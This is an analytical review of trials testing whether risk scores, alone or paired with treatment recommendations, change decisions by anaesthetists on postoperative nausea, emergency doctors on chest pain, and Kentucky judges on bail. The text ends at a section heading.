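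Doctors' own reports would have suggested that they conveyed the risk of death more often. *Physician Self-assessment of Shared Decision-making in Simulated Intensive Care Unit Family Meetings* reports that 61 of 76 intensive-care doctors, after reading transcripts of their own simulated meetings, believed that they had conveyed the patient's risk of death. Colleagues who read the same transcripts without knowing those answers agreed in only 42 of the 61 cases. One doctor had called the patient "very, very sick" and among the sicker people on the unit, but the colleague did not count this as telling the family that he might die.

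## Anaesthetists and the risk of nausea after surgery

Nausea after surgery is less serious than a poor prognosis but easier to study. It affects about 30% of surgical patients in the 24 hours after a general anaesthetic, drugs prevent some of it, and researchers know by the next day whether a patient has been sick. Two studies at the University Medical Center Utrecht used the same prediction model in the same department. The first showed anaesthetists only the probability of nausea or vomiting, and the second added a recommended number of preventive drugs.

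The anaesthetists could choose from four preventive measures: the drugs ondansetron, droperidol and dexamethasone, and anaesthesia with an intravenous drug instead of an inhaled gas. Guidelines already advised using more measures for patients at higher risk. The anaesthetists therefore had to decide how many to use, and each additional measure needs its own risk threshold.

### From a patient to a number of drugs

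The model adds up seven facts about the patient and the operation. Kappen and colleagues give the weights:

score = 0.12 − 0.017 × age + 0.36 if female − 0.50 if a smoker + 0.60 if the patient has had motion sickness or nausea after surgery + 0.48 for abdominal or middle ear surgery + 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic − 1.16 if the patient goes home the same day

The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

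For example, a 50-year-old woman who does not smoke and has no history of nausea is having an abdominal operation under an inhaled anaesthetic and will stay in hospital overnight. Her score is 0.12 − 0.85 + 0.36 + 0.48 + 0.35 = 0.46, which gives a probability of 61%. If she were going home the same day, her score would be −0.70 and the probability 33%.

When planning the first study, the researchers assumed each drug cuts the risk by about a quarter. One drug would then bring the woman's risk from 61% to 46%, two to just under 35%, and three to 26%. The anaesthetist can't determine from the 61% alone how many drugs to give. Suppose a hospital decides to bring every patient's risk below 35%, a target invented for this example. Its rule would recommend two drugs for the woman who stays overnight and none for the woman who goes home. The recommendations in the second Utrecht study also based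 treatment on categories of risk, largely following the international guidelines.

### The trial of the probability alone

Between March 2006 and December 2007, the researchers randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients having planned surgery. They analysed results for the 57 who had treated at least 50 patients each. Of these, 31 saw each patient's risk on the computer screen throughout the operation, and 26 gave their usual care.

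Besides receiving risk scores, the first group attended teaching sessions on how the model worked and how effective each drug was. After a year, they received an email with the number of their own patients who had been sick. But nobody told them how many drugs to give at each level of risk.

The anaesthetists who saw the risk changed their prescribing. The table compares the two groups at five levels of predicted risk, each covering about a tenth of the patients. The averages come from the trial's counts of the measures each patient received. "Sick" means any nausea, vomiting or rescue treatment within 24 hours, counted only among patients with complete follow-up.

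| Predicted risk | Measures per patient, usual care | Measures per patient, risk shown | Sick, usual care | Sick, risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 18% | 20% |
| 33–37% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 38% | 34% |
| 47–52% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 55% | 58% |
| 52–59% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 68% |

Anaesthetists who saw the predicted risk gave, on average, about half a preventive measure more to the patients most likely to be sick, and slightly less to those least likely to be. This is good evidence against the claim that a score without a decision rule doesn't change decisions, though the teaching and feedback may have caused some of the change.

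Across all patients, the average number of preventive measures rose only from about 0.66 to 0.75. The trial's main regression gives a rate ratio of 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4), but it lets the effect vary with predicted risk, so this ratio is not an average over all patients.

Nausea and vomiting were almost as common when anaesthetists saw the predicted risk (41% of patients) as under usual care (43%). The odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.10. Even this small difference may partly reflect the mix of patients, since 38% of those whose anaesthetists saw the risk went home the same day, compared with 27% of those under usual care.

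If each extra measure cut the risk by a quarter, such a small change in prescribing would have lowered the overall rate of sickness by only about two percentage points. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall of ten points, because they expected high-risk patients to get more than one extra drug. The trial therefore rules out the large benefit they hoped for, but not the small one that the extra prevention should have produced.

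This explanation fits the patients at highest risk less well. Receiving half a preventive measure more, on average, should have reduced the share who were sick from 69% to about 60%, but 68% were still sick. That could be chance, since the tenth of patients with the next-highest risk improved by about as much as expected. It could also mean that the drugs work less well in ordinary patients than in the trials that established their value, which often enrolled only high-risk groups such as women having keyhole surgery. The researchers considered this possibility and a third, that the model's predictions were no better than the anaesthetists' own judgement. Even under usual care, patients at the highest risk received about four times as much prevention as those at the lowest, so the anaesthetists clearly knew a good deal about risk already.

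### The effort of using a probability

As the trial was ending, the researchers interviewed eight of its doctors and then sent a survey to all 57. *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2015) reports that most made decisions about nausea intuitively. One trainee who had seen the scores knew roughly what raised the risk, but said that "in my mind, I am not actually calculating the risk". A junior specialist had used the displayed numbers for a while, then relied on them less and could not explain why.

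Kappen and colleagues argue that a doctor given only a probability has to abandon this quick, intuitive way of deciding. The doctor must combine the number with what the model omits, such as whether the patient is diabetic and might be harmed by dexamethasone, and then choose a treatment. This takes attention during an operation, when the doctor has more dangerous complications to watch for. Several interviewees regarded nausea as a side effect of anaesthesia rather than a complication, so they had little reason to make the effort.

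The doctors' own thresholds support this account. When the anaesthetists joined the trial, the researchers asked them at what risk they would give preventive treatment, and the median answer was 30% in both groups. Yet among patients with a predicted risk between 42% and 47% whose anaesthetists saw that figure, 39% received no preventive treatment. Some doctors had named a higher threshold, and some patients may have had a good reason to avoid the drugs. Still, many anaesthetists seem not to have applied their stated thresholds in the operating theatre.

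Doctors who had worked with the scores expected to usually follow a recommendation if given one. One senior specialist had mixed feelings, because doctors like to decide for themselves, but thought that once the advice was proven to work "you would be a fool not to follow" it. Doctors in the usual-care group saw less need for advice and thought of the score mainly as a reminder. The survey, which 53 of the 57 doctors completed, found the same difference between the groups.

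This evidence for recommendations is weaker than it first appears. The researchers chose the survey comparison only after the interviews had suggested it, and they used a set of questions whose answers were not very consistent with one another. Doctors with a more favourable attitude to preventing nausea had not given more drugs for it during the trial, so what doctors said about a future recommendation may not predict what they would do. Kappen and colleagues also could not tell whether the doctors found the task too much work or did not know how to do it. A recommendation would help in either case, but training would help only if they did not know how.

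### Adding a recommended number of drugs

The second study, *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015), compared a period of usual care with a later period in which anaesthetists saw the risk and a treatment recommendation on screen. It included 1,483 patients who had planned surgery and stayed in hospital.

With the recommendation, anaesthetists gave 0.5 more drugs (interval 0.4 to 0.6) to patients at greater risk. This time the patients benefited, with an odds ratio for nausea and vomiting of 0.60 (interval 0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (interval 0.28 to 0.72) among high-risk patients. If half of all patients would be sick under usual care, an odds ratio of 0.60 means that about 38% would be sick with the recommendation.

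Kappen and colleagues thought that the thresholds could go lower still. They concluded that a hospital that wanted to eliminate postoperative nausea would have to accept wider use of the drugs and recommend them at lower levels of risk. It would then give drugs to more patients who would have been well without them, and would have to judge that the benefit to the others justified this.

### Weighing the two studies

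The contrast between the studies looks like strong evidence for adding advice to a score, and Kappen and colleagues interpreted it that way in 2018. The main weakness, which they acknowledged, is that the second study was a before-after comparison, so other changes in the department could have contributed to the improvement.

They pointed to one such influence themselves. Of the 42 specialists who treated patients in the second study, 34 had been randomised in the first and had received its results. These doctors knew that the earlier increase in prescribing had not been enough to reduce nausea, which might have led them to give more drugs with or without advice on the screen. If they had already started doing so before the second study began, prescribing would have been higher in both of its periods, and the comparison between them would still be valid. But the results might not apply to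 other hospitals, because doctors who have spent nearly two years in a trial about nausea may be unusually ready to take advice on it.

Kappen and colleagues defend the result by noting that both the change in prescribing and the fall in nausea depended on the patient's predicted risk, as one would expect if the recommendation caused them. A general rise in the use of anti-nausea drugs would probably not have produced that pattern, but a gradual move towards following the guidelines might have, because the guidelines also called for more treatment at higher risk.

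Nausea also fell by more than the extra drugs would be expected to achieve. If half of all patients would otherwise be sick and each drug cuts the risk by a quarter, giving each patient half a drug more would lower the rate to about 43%, not 38%. The confidence interval includes this smaller fall, and the patients at highest risk may have received more than half a drug extra. But some of the improvement may have come from luck or other changes in care.

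Prescribing differed less between the two studies than the outcomes suggest. In the first trial, anaesthetists who saw only the probability gave patients whose risk was above 42% about 0.3 more preventive measures on average. In the second, where anaesthetists also saw a recommendation, the increase for higher-risk patients was 0.5. The studies defined higher risk differently, so the comparison is rough, but the recommendation seems to have strengthened an effect that the score already had. The second study also excluded patients who went home the same day. Their risk is much lower, so the remaining patients had more nausea to prevent.

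The model's discrimination is only moderate, at 0.68, which limits what any rule based on it can achieve. Of 100 patients like the woman with a 61% risk, about 39 would not have been sick even without drugs, but a rule would give them the same drugs as the other 61. Moderate discrimination can't explain why nausea fell in only one of the studies, since both used the same model. If anything, the model probably discriminated less well in the second study, because going home the same day is one of its strongest predictors and every patient in that study stayed in hospital.

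Even if the second study had been randomised, the improvement might still be due less to the advice itself than to the amount of treatment it called for. A recommendation includes both an instruction to act on the risk and a specific amount of treatment. If the Utrecht advice had been to give one drug to everyone with a risk above 50%, it would have been just as directive, but it might have prevented little nausea.

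### Reminders in other hospitals

Another Dutch team, led by Kooij, tested prompts tied to a hospital guideline. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) summarise two of the team's studies in *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care*. In the first, published in 2010 with 5,652 patients, a computer reminder suggested preventive drugs when staff were about to deviate from the guideline. Adherence rose from 39% to 79%. In the second, published in 2012 with 2,662 patients, reminders appeared in both the pre-surgery assessment clinic and the operating theatre. The rate of nausea and vomiting fell from 27% to 23%.

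These studies were not randomised either, and neither tested a risk score without a prompt. They do suggest that doctors often leave out preventive drugs because they forget them when treating the patient. A reminder addresses forgetting directly, whether or not the doctor finds probabilities hard to interpret.

In the 2012 study, the share of patients who received dexamethasone rose from 82% to 91% among those at high risk and from 14% to 21% among those at low risk. In the Utrecht trial, anaesthetists who saw only the probability gave slightly less preventive treatment to patients at the lowest risk. Prompts may increase treatment even for patients who have little need of it, whereas a probability alone also gives doctors a reason to treat less.

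An American study shows that explicit advice does not always reduce nausea. *Automated feedback modestly improves perioperative treatment adherence of postoperative nausea and vomiting* describes a programme at one hospital, with 57,401 patients between 2015 and 2017. Anaesthetic staff first received emails about which of their past patients had been sick, and later a daily email before surgery that recommended preventive treatment according to each patient's risk. Cai and colleagues report that adherence to the guideline rose by 5.5 percentage points and fewer patients needed rescue drugs, but the rate of nausea and vomiting did not change. Adherence rose much less than in Kooij's study, and one reason may be that Kooij's reminders appeared on the screen during the operation instead of arriving by email beforehand.

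Vanderbilt University designed a study to test how much the timing and place of such advice matter. Its registry entry, *Real-time Decision Support for Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting (PONV) Prophylaxis*, describes three phases covering 27,034 patients: one with no support, one with a first form of advice, such as emails, and one with a further form, such as on-screen notices at the start and end of surgery. Staff were free to ignore the advice. The study was not randomised. Every message included a recommended number of measures, so the study could compare ways of delivering advice but could not compare advice with a probability alone.

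## Emergency doctors and patients with chest pain

An emergency doctor has a few hours to decide whether a patient with chest pain can go home. *Effect of Using the HEART Score in Patients With Chest Pain* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 20% of these patients have an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the threat of one. For most of the others, the cause is not dangerous. But about half of the patients with the syndrome lack the classic symptoms, so doctors admit and test many people who turn out to be well, and still send home a few who have the syndrome.

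In several trials with emergency doctors and patients with chest pain, either a probability without advice changed decisions or a score with advice did not. These results are not what we would expect if scores changed decisions only when they came with advice.

### A probability printed on the electrocardiogram

*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (Selker and colleagues, 1998) reports the largest trial of giving doctors a probability without advice. The trial covered 10,689 patients in ten American emergency departments. ACI-TIPI is a formula that estimates the probability that too little blood is reaching the heart muscle. Doctors order an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, for nearly every patient with chest pain, and in the trial a computer printed the ACI-TIPI probability on some patients' ECGs and not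 on others.

Doctors could send a patient home, to an ordinary ward, to a telemetry unit (where monitors track the heart's rhythm), or to the coronary care unit, which provides the closest supervision. The table shows where they sent several groups of patients.

| Patients | Destination | No probability printed | Probability printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ischaemia, at hospitals with many coronary care beds and few telemetry beds | Coronary care | 15% | 12% |
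| | Home | 49% | 52% |
| Seen by unsupervised residents, at all hospitals | Coronary care | 14% | 10% |
| | Telemetry | 39% | 31% |
| | Home | 45% | 56% |
| Stable angina, at hospitals with many coronary care beds | Coronary care | 26% | 13% |
| | Home | 20% | 22% |
| Stable angina, at hospitals with many telemetry beds | Telemetry | 68% | 59% |
| | Home | 10% | 21% |

The clearest change was among unsupervised residents (doctors still in specialist training), who sent home 11 more of every 100 patients, a relative increase of 25% (confidence interval 8% to 45%). These doctors had the least experience, so they were more likely to learn something from a computed probability. The changes in the first group are small enough to be due to chance.

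Doctors who had the probability still admitted the patients who needed a bed. At hospitals with many coronary care and telemetry beds, 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina went to those units, whether or not their doctors had the probability. A later study, *Prognostic utility of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)*, reports that deaths within 30 days were similar in the two groups.

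These subgroup results call for some caution, because anyone who divides patients in enough ways will find some differences by chance. Selker and colleagues also describe the trial as controlled, not randomised. However, they expected the effect to vary with bed capacity and supervision, which makes the pattern more believable. Their projection of more than 200,000 fewer unnecessary hospital admissions a year in the United States is much less certain, because it assumes that doctors everywhere would respond the same way.

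*Prognostic utility* argues for replacing the printed percentage with a 20% cut-off because a yes-or-no result is simpler to use. This resembles the Utrecht argument that probabilities take effort to interpret. In that preliminary study, every patient who had a major cardiac event within 30 days had scored above 20%. This supports the cut-off as a predictor, but the study did not test whether giving it to doctors would change their decisions.

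### A probability for the doctor and the patient

*Randomized trial of computerized quantitative pretest probability in low-risk chest pain patients* (Kline, Zeitouni and colleagues, 2009) tested giving the probability to patients as well as doctors. A computer searched a database for earlier patients who matched the new one on eight features, such as age, sex and history of coronary disease, and used the share of them who had an acute coronary syndrome as the new patient's probability. The doctor and the patient each received a printout showing the probability as a percentage and as a picture made of icons. The control group received no printout. The researchers enrolled 400 patients and analysed 369.

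They also asked each doctor for an estimate before randomisation. The doctors' average was 4%, and so was the computer's. Yet patients in the printout group fared differently:

| | Control group | Printout group | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted, with no significant heart or vessel disease found | 11% | 5% | −0.2 to 11 points |
| Chest imaging with more than a small radiation dose and a negative result | 20% | 9% | 3.8 to 18 points |
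| Readmitted within seven days | 11% | 4% | 2.5 to 13.2 points |
| Very satisfied with the doctor's explanation | 38% | 49% | 0.9 to 21 points |

Doctors missed or delayed one diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome in the control group and none in the printout group, but the trial had too few cases to show that using the printout is safe.

Why the number changed what the doctors did is puzzling, because they already knew it, at least on average. Their estimates for individual patients may often have differed from the printout's, even though the averages matched. Or the printout may have changed the doctors' threshold for ordering a scan. A doctor who can show a patient a 2% risk on paper may be more comfortable leaving out a scan, and the patient may be less inclined to ask for one. Because both received the printout, the trial can't separate its effect on the doctor from its effect on the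 patient.

The choice of patients probably helped too. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Critical Review Form*, the researchers enrolled patients only if the doctor had no definite plan to admit them, which excluded many cases where the decision was already made.

According to the same review, doctors ordered 129 stress tests in the printout group and 124 in the control group, so those with the printout did not test less. They chose tests with less radiation, and it is hard to see why a probability would have that effect. The trial also had several endpoints, which raises the odds that one or two differed by chance. Kline had a financial interest too. The disclosures in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* list him as vice-president and medical director of the company that marketed the software. The result is encouraging for bare probabilities,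 but it needs independent replication.

### Advice on flowsheets and stickers

Lee, Pearson and Johnson (1995) tested giving doctors explicit advice with almost no effort to get them to use it. Their trial at an urban teaching hospital covered 1,921 patients with chest pain. It ran in six 14-week cycles, each with five weeks of the intervention and five weeks without it, separated by two-week gaps. During the intervention weeks, doctors received a risk estimate and a triage recommendation on flowsheets and stickers while they were assessing the patient. If they admitted the patient, they received further advice in the same form every day before morning rounds.

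Doctors admitted 52% of patients in the intervention weeks and 51% in the control weeks. In both, they sent 10% to coronary care and the average stay was 4.9 days. Average costs differed by less than 2%. Even patients at low risk of a heart attack, for whom the advice should have mattered most, received the same care as before.

Lee and colleagues attributed the failure to relying on "information alone". Passive delivery leaves out most of what might make a doctor act on advice. Nobody explained where the estimate came from or discussed a case with the doctor. Doctors didn't have to respond to the sticker, so those who disagreed with it or never read it could carry on without giving a reason. In the Pennsylvania cancer clinics, by contrast, oncologists had to tick a box if they didn't want the reminder.

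But a lack of human contact can't be the whole explanation. SUPPORT assigned a nurse to talk to doctors, patients and families, and it failed too. The ACI-TIPI printout was as impersonal as Lee's stickers, but it changed decisions. One difference is that the ACI-TIPI score was printed on the ECG, which doctors have to look at anyway, whereas a flowsheet is an extra sheet to read.

Lee's trial was also small enough that it could have missed a change of three percentage points in admission rates, like the one among patients without ischaemia in the ACI-TIPI trial. If about half the patients came in the intervention weeks, chance alone could have shifted the difference in rates by four or five points either way. The trial would probably have detected a change of 11 points across all patients.

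### Doctors who learned before the trial began

A much smaller study accidentally exposed another weakness in Lee's design. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) tested whether residents at a 100-bed rural hospital would use coronary care more selectively if they had probability charts printed on cards. The residents had the cards every other week for a year. They had to choose between the coronary care unit and an ordinary nursing bed with a monitor.

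The cards had no detectable effect on the odds of a patient going to coronary care (odds ratio 1.05 between weeks with and without them). But when the researchers compared the trial with earlier periods, they found that use of coronary care had already fallen steeply (odds ratio 0.165) at least six months before the trial, after someone described the instrument at a departmental conference. If 60% of patients had gone to coronary care before the talk, an odds ratio of that size would mean only about 20% went afterwards.

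After the talk, the residents chose patients for coronary care as accurately as the instrument could at its best cut-off, whether or not they consulted the cards. Green and Mehr suggest that learning about the instrument had drawn the residents' attention to the most important clinical facts, so the cards gave them no further help.

Suppose a score would reduce coronary care admissions from 30% to 20%. Doctors who use it for a few weeks learn which patients to worry about, and they keep four fifths of the improvement when the researchers take the score away. They then admit 22% of patients in the control weeks, so the measured difference is two points instead of ten. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting one a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many patients. If the doctors keep all of the improvement, the trial can't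 detect it, however many patients it includes.

Lee's two-week gaps might have been long enough for doctors to lose the habit of checking a flowsheet, but too short for them to forget what they had learned from it. If doctors in the ACI-TIPI trial saw ECGs both with and without the risk score, learning could have narrowed the difference there as well, making the measured effect smaller than the true one.

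The rural study is weak evidence that a single talk can change doctors' decisions. It had only 89 patients in the trial year and 203 in the other periods, and the fall in coronary care use comes from a before-after comparison. The study is better evidence about trial design. Researchers looking only at the alternating weeks would have concluded that the instrument was useless, and only the earlier records suggested otherwise.

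### Scores with an action for each band

The HEART score gives a patient 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. In the trial by Poldervaart and colleagues, doctors were advised to reassure patients with a total of 0 to 3 points and send them home without further tests, keep those with 4 to 6 points in hospital for observation, and promptly arrange invasive treatment for those with 7 or more. Doctors could override these recommendations, and the researchers asked for their reasons when they did.

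This stepped-wedge trial included 3,648 patients at nine Dutch hospitals, with one hospital switching from usual care to the score every six weeks. The design limits the kind of learning that spoiled the rural study, because each hospital's control period came first and its doctors were told not to calculate the score during it. The researchers also promoted the score actively, giving presentations and teaching residents, nurses and cardiologists face to face. Doctors calculated the score for 97% of patients.

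The share of patients sent home within four hours rose from 30.9% to 34.8%, but after adjustment for time and hospital the difference was 0.7 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 7.0. The rate of major cardiac events within six weeks did not exceed the rate under usual care by more than the preset margin. Average costs were €197 lower per patient, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

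Doctors overrode the advice for 291 of the 715 low-risk patients (41%), but for only 12% of high-risk patients. In most of the low-risk overrides, doctors observed the patient for longer or admitted them, and many overrides involved a second troponin test. Doctors gave no reason for 55% of these overrides and cited intuition for 24%. They admitted 67 low-risk patients, seven of whom had cardiac ischaemia.

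These overrides may reflect a different risk threshold rather than mere stubbornness. Among low-risk patients, 2.0% had a major cardiac event within six weeks. Under the threshold formula, a doctor willing to discharge at 2% treats a missed case as at most 49 times as bad as a needless admission. If the doctor's threshold is 1%, the ratio is 99 to one, and the formula favors keeping the average low-risk patient in hospital. *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of rapid protocols for chest pain, notes that many clinicians consider even a 1.7% risk too high. The 2.0% figure also depends on what counts as an event. Poldervaart and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 1.0% if unstable angina and planned procedures to open or bypass arteries were excluded.

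An American team designed the HEART Pathway to bring the risk below 1%. It combines the score with a second troponin test three hours after the first, and patients go home only if both tests are normal. In a trial described in *The HEART Pathway Randomized Controlled Trial One-year Outcomes* (2019), the team randomised 282 patients to the pathway or usual care. Study staff gave the doctor the patient's ECG and a worksheet to complete at the bedside, and the result led to a recommendation.

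Doctors discharged 39.7% of the pathway group early, without stress testing or angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries), compared with 18.4% of the usual-care group. The median stay was 9.9 hours in the pathway group and 21.9 hours in the usual-care group. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* reports that none of the low-risk patients had a major cardiac event within 30 days, but there were only 66 of them, so the true rate could have been as high as 4% or 5%. Doctors still overrode the advice for 29% of low-risk patients.

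The two trials differed in usual care as well as in the second blood test. In the Dutch hospitals, 66% of patients under usual care already went home without being admitted. In the American hospital, guidelines called for stress testing or imaging even in low-risk patients, and most of the control group stayed for these tests. An instruction to send patients home without them could therefore change far more decisions there. Neither trial gave any doctors the score without the advice, so neither can show how much the advice contributed.

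In routine use, the gain appears to have been smaller. In *Safely Identifying Emergency Department Patients With Acute Chest Pain for Early Discharge*, Mahler, Lenoir and colleagues (2018) tested whether introducing the pathway more widely would be safe and reduce hospital stays. *Rural and socioeconomic differences in the effectiveness of the HEART Pathway* reports that the share of rural patients admitted to hospital within 30 days fell from 59.3% before the pathway was introduced to 56.0% afterwards. Among those the pathway classed as low-risk, only 0.2% died or had a heart attack. But 18% of rural patients had an incomplete score or lacked the second blood test, so their doctors had no full result to act on.

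In *Clinical Care Delivery in Chest Pain Patients Without an Acute Coronary Syndrome*, a 2025 cohort study, doctors calculated a HEART score for 24.6% of patients, and they admitted some patients despite a documented low score.

### Faster tests and crowded departments

RAPIDx AI, a trial in 12 Australian hospitals, tested AI-based decision support for patients with raised troponin. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) reports that doctors made better use of recommended drugs and chose patients for angiography more appropriately. Cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and unplanned readmissions over six months did not fall. The support changed what doctors did without a detectable benefit to patients, much as the bare probability did in Utrecht.

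The PRESC1SE-MI trial, which reported its results in August 2026, compared two versions of a decision rule. Both combine clinical assessment with two troponin tests, taken three hours apart in the older version and one hour apart in the newer one. According to the European Society of Cardiology, the trial covered 67,624 visits at 20 hospitals in 11 countries, and the hospitals switched to the faster rule at staggered dates. AlphaGalileo, a research news service, reports that staff took the second sample nearly two hours earlier under the faster rule, but the median stay was 309 minutes in both groups and the share of patients discharged directly did not rise.

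Patients were no less safe under the faster rule, with about 1.1% dying or having a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 1.2% under the slower one. The researchers suspect that organisation mattered more than the speed of the blood test, and the University of Basel (2026) lists staff shortages, bed capacity and the need for further tests among the likely causes of delay. ReachMD's *0/1-Hour vs 0/3-Hour Troponin Pathways in Suspected ACS* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the same two rules that also found no clear gain in speed. Doctors discharged 21.8% of patients within four hours under the faster rule and 19.2% under the slower one, a difference that could be due to chance. The investigators blamed slow results from the central laboratory, among other constraints.

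LEGEND, another 2026 trial, had a better result with a narrower group, patients who arrived with almost no troponin in their blood (at most 2 nanograms per litre). ReachMD's *LEGEND Trial Shortens Emergency Department Stay With Troponin Strategy* (2026) reports that the average stay was 3.6 hours shorter than under standard care, more patients went home safely within four hours, and there was less cardiac testing. Patients with such a low first result are among the easiest to send home, since there is little for a specialist to review and no need to find a bed.

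### What separates the successes from the failures

Doctors in the ACI-TIPI trial changed their decisions after seeing only a probability, while doctors in Lee's trial did not change theirs after receiving explicit recommendations. Whether doctors received advice therefore does not explain the differences between these trials.

The amount of needless care at each site explains more of the difference in results. Unsupervised residents were admitting many patients who could have gone home, and so were doctors at the American hospital that tested the HEART Pathway. The rural residents had already become selective by the time they received their cards, and the Dutch hospitals were already sending two thirds of patients home. But Lee's hospital admitted half of its patients, including some at low risk, so a shortage of needless admissions probably doesn't explain why that trial failed. The way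 doctors received the information is a more likely cause. In the more successful trials, doctors either saw the information on a tracing they had to read or got it directly from a member of the research team.

Doctors are also more likely to follow a decision rule if they find its risk threshold acceptable. The HEART Pathway included a second blood test, which addressed the fear of missing a heart attack. The Dutch rule did not address that fear, and more doctors overrode it. The comparison is rough because the trials counted overrides differently and took place in different health systems. Still, it suggests that researchers who find many overrides should ask what level of risk doctors would accept before trying to make the advice more forceful.

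PRESC1SE-MI points to a delay that neither a better score nor firmer advice would remove. After the doctor has made the decision, the patient may still wait hours for a specialist or a bed.

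## Bail decisions in Kentucky and other American courts

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. If those terms include money the defendant cannot pay, the defendant stays in jail. McKay describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent the next 83 days in jail. Bail is meant to bring defendants back to court and protect the public in the meantime, so the judge has to predict what each defendant will do if released.

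Kentucky has used a score to help with that prediction since 1976. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation without changing how officials calculated the score. This change allows a direct comparison between the score alone and the same score with a recommendation, which the two Utrecht studies do not allow.

### The score and the law of 2011

From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers, who are court employees, scored each defendant on twelve yes-or-no questions. Being charged while another case was pending added 7 points, the most for any item, and a past conviction for escape added 3. Four items added 2 points each: no verified local address, a missed court date, a past misdemeanour conviction, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. The other six added 1 point each. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

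Within 24 hours of booking, the officer telephoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could also mention the risk band. The judge then decided in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. Judges heard the band but not the points, and nobody told them what chance of misconduct "moderate" stood for. This presentation was assistive, and vaguer than the percentages the Utrecht anaesthetists saw.

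House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. It recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls "lenient bail", and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. About 90% of cases fell into the two lower bands, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Recommending leniency only for scores below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, but the legislature chose a far more lenient threshold because it wanted to reduce the jail population.

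A defendant who has another case pending (7 points), once missed a court date (2), has a misdemeanour conviction (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13. The officer reports a moderate risk, and the law recommends release without money bail. An old felony conviction would raise the score to 14. The officer would then report a high risk, and the judge would receive no recommendation.

### Before and after the law

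Albright first measured the effect of the recommendation with a difference-in-differences comparison of more than 130,000 initial bail decisions. The comparison group was the high-risk cases, which gained no recommendation in June 2011. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points more among the low- and moderate-risk cases, from a starting rate of 31%, a relative increase of about 50%.

Lenient bail became more common at every score from 0 to 13. Before the law, judges granted it to 60% of defendants with a score of 0, and the law raised that rate by 14.8 percentage points. At a score of 13, the rate started at 18% and rose by 10.1 points, a smaller increase in points but a much larger one relative to the starting rate.

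Albright had less than three months of comparable decisions from before the law to check whether the two groups had been changing in parallel, because Kentucky had revised the scoring weights on 18 March 2011. The two groups did move together in those months. The bill, which was about 150 pages long, also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That could have changed the mix of defendants judges saw, so Albright dropped those offences from the data.

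### Either side of the cut-off

Albright's second design focuses on cases near the cut-off. After the law took effect, judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14. The estimated rate for defendants just below the cut-off was 12.7 percentage points higher, though their risk was almost the same.

The recommendation explains only part of the jump. The label also changes at that point, from high to moderate, and defendants just above the cut-off are more likely to have a felony conviction (about 60%, compared with 40% just below). Both differences existed before the law, when there were no recommendations, so Albright measured the jump in that earlier period and subtracted it from the later one. The table shows the results at this cut-off and at the lower one, between low and moderate risk.

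| Cut-off | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference of 6.2 percentage points at the upper cut-off is about 40% of the 16% base rate. At the lower cut-off, where defendants on both sides received the same recommendation, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

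### Judges who had not been using the score

The law also required officers to include the risk band in the call, which had previously been optional. Judges who had not been hearing the band began to receive the score and the advice at the same time, so the 6.2 points could include some effect of the score itself.

Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk to estimate how often judges used the label before the law required them to consider it. Changing the label from moderate to low raised the rate of lenient bail by 9.9 percentage points after the law, compared with 7.9 points before it. If the label has the same effect whenever a judge hears it, judges must already have been using it in 7.9/9.9 of cases, or about 80%.

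At the upper cut-off, judges therefore newly heard the band in about 20% of cases. Before the law, the label and the felony convictions together produced a jump of 6.5 points. Even if the label caused the whole jump, its full effect would be at most 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points. A fifth of 8.1 is 1.6, so judges newly hearing the band accounts for between zero and 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40% in lenient bail for these marginal cases.

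The range is less precise than it looks because it is calculated as if the 80% were exact, but that figure comes from less than three months of decisions made before the law. If judges had been using the band in only half of cases, the lower bound would be about zero.

Another of Albright's checks, which does not rely on the 80% figure, uses the roughly 7% of cases in which someone with a score of 0 was charged with a misdemeanour. A judge could tell at once that such a defendant was low-risk, so hearing the risk band would have added almost nothing. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose from 66%, by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. This is the study's most convincing evidence that the law did more than inform judges about risk.

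### Sharing the blame for a mistake

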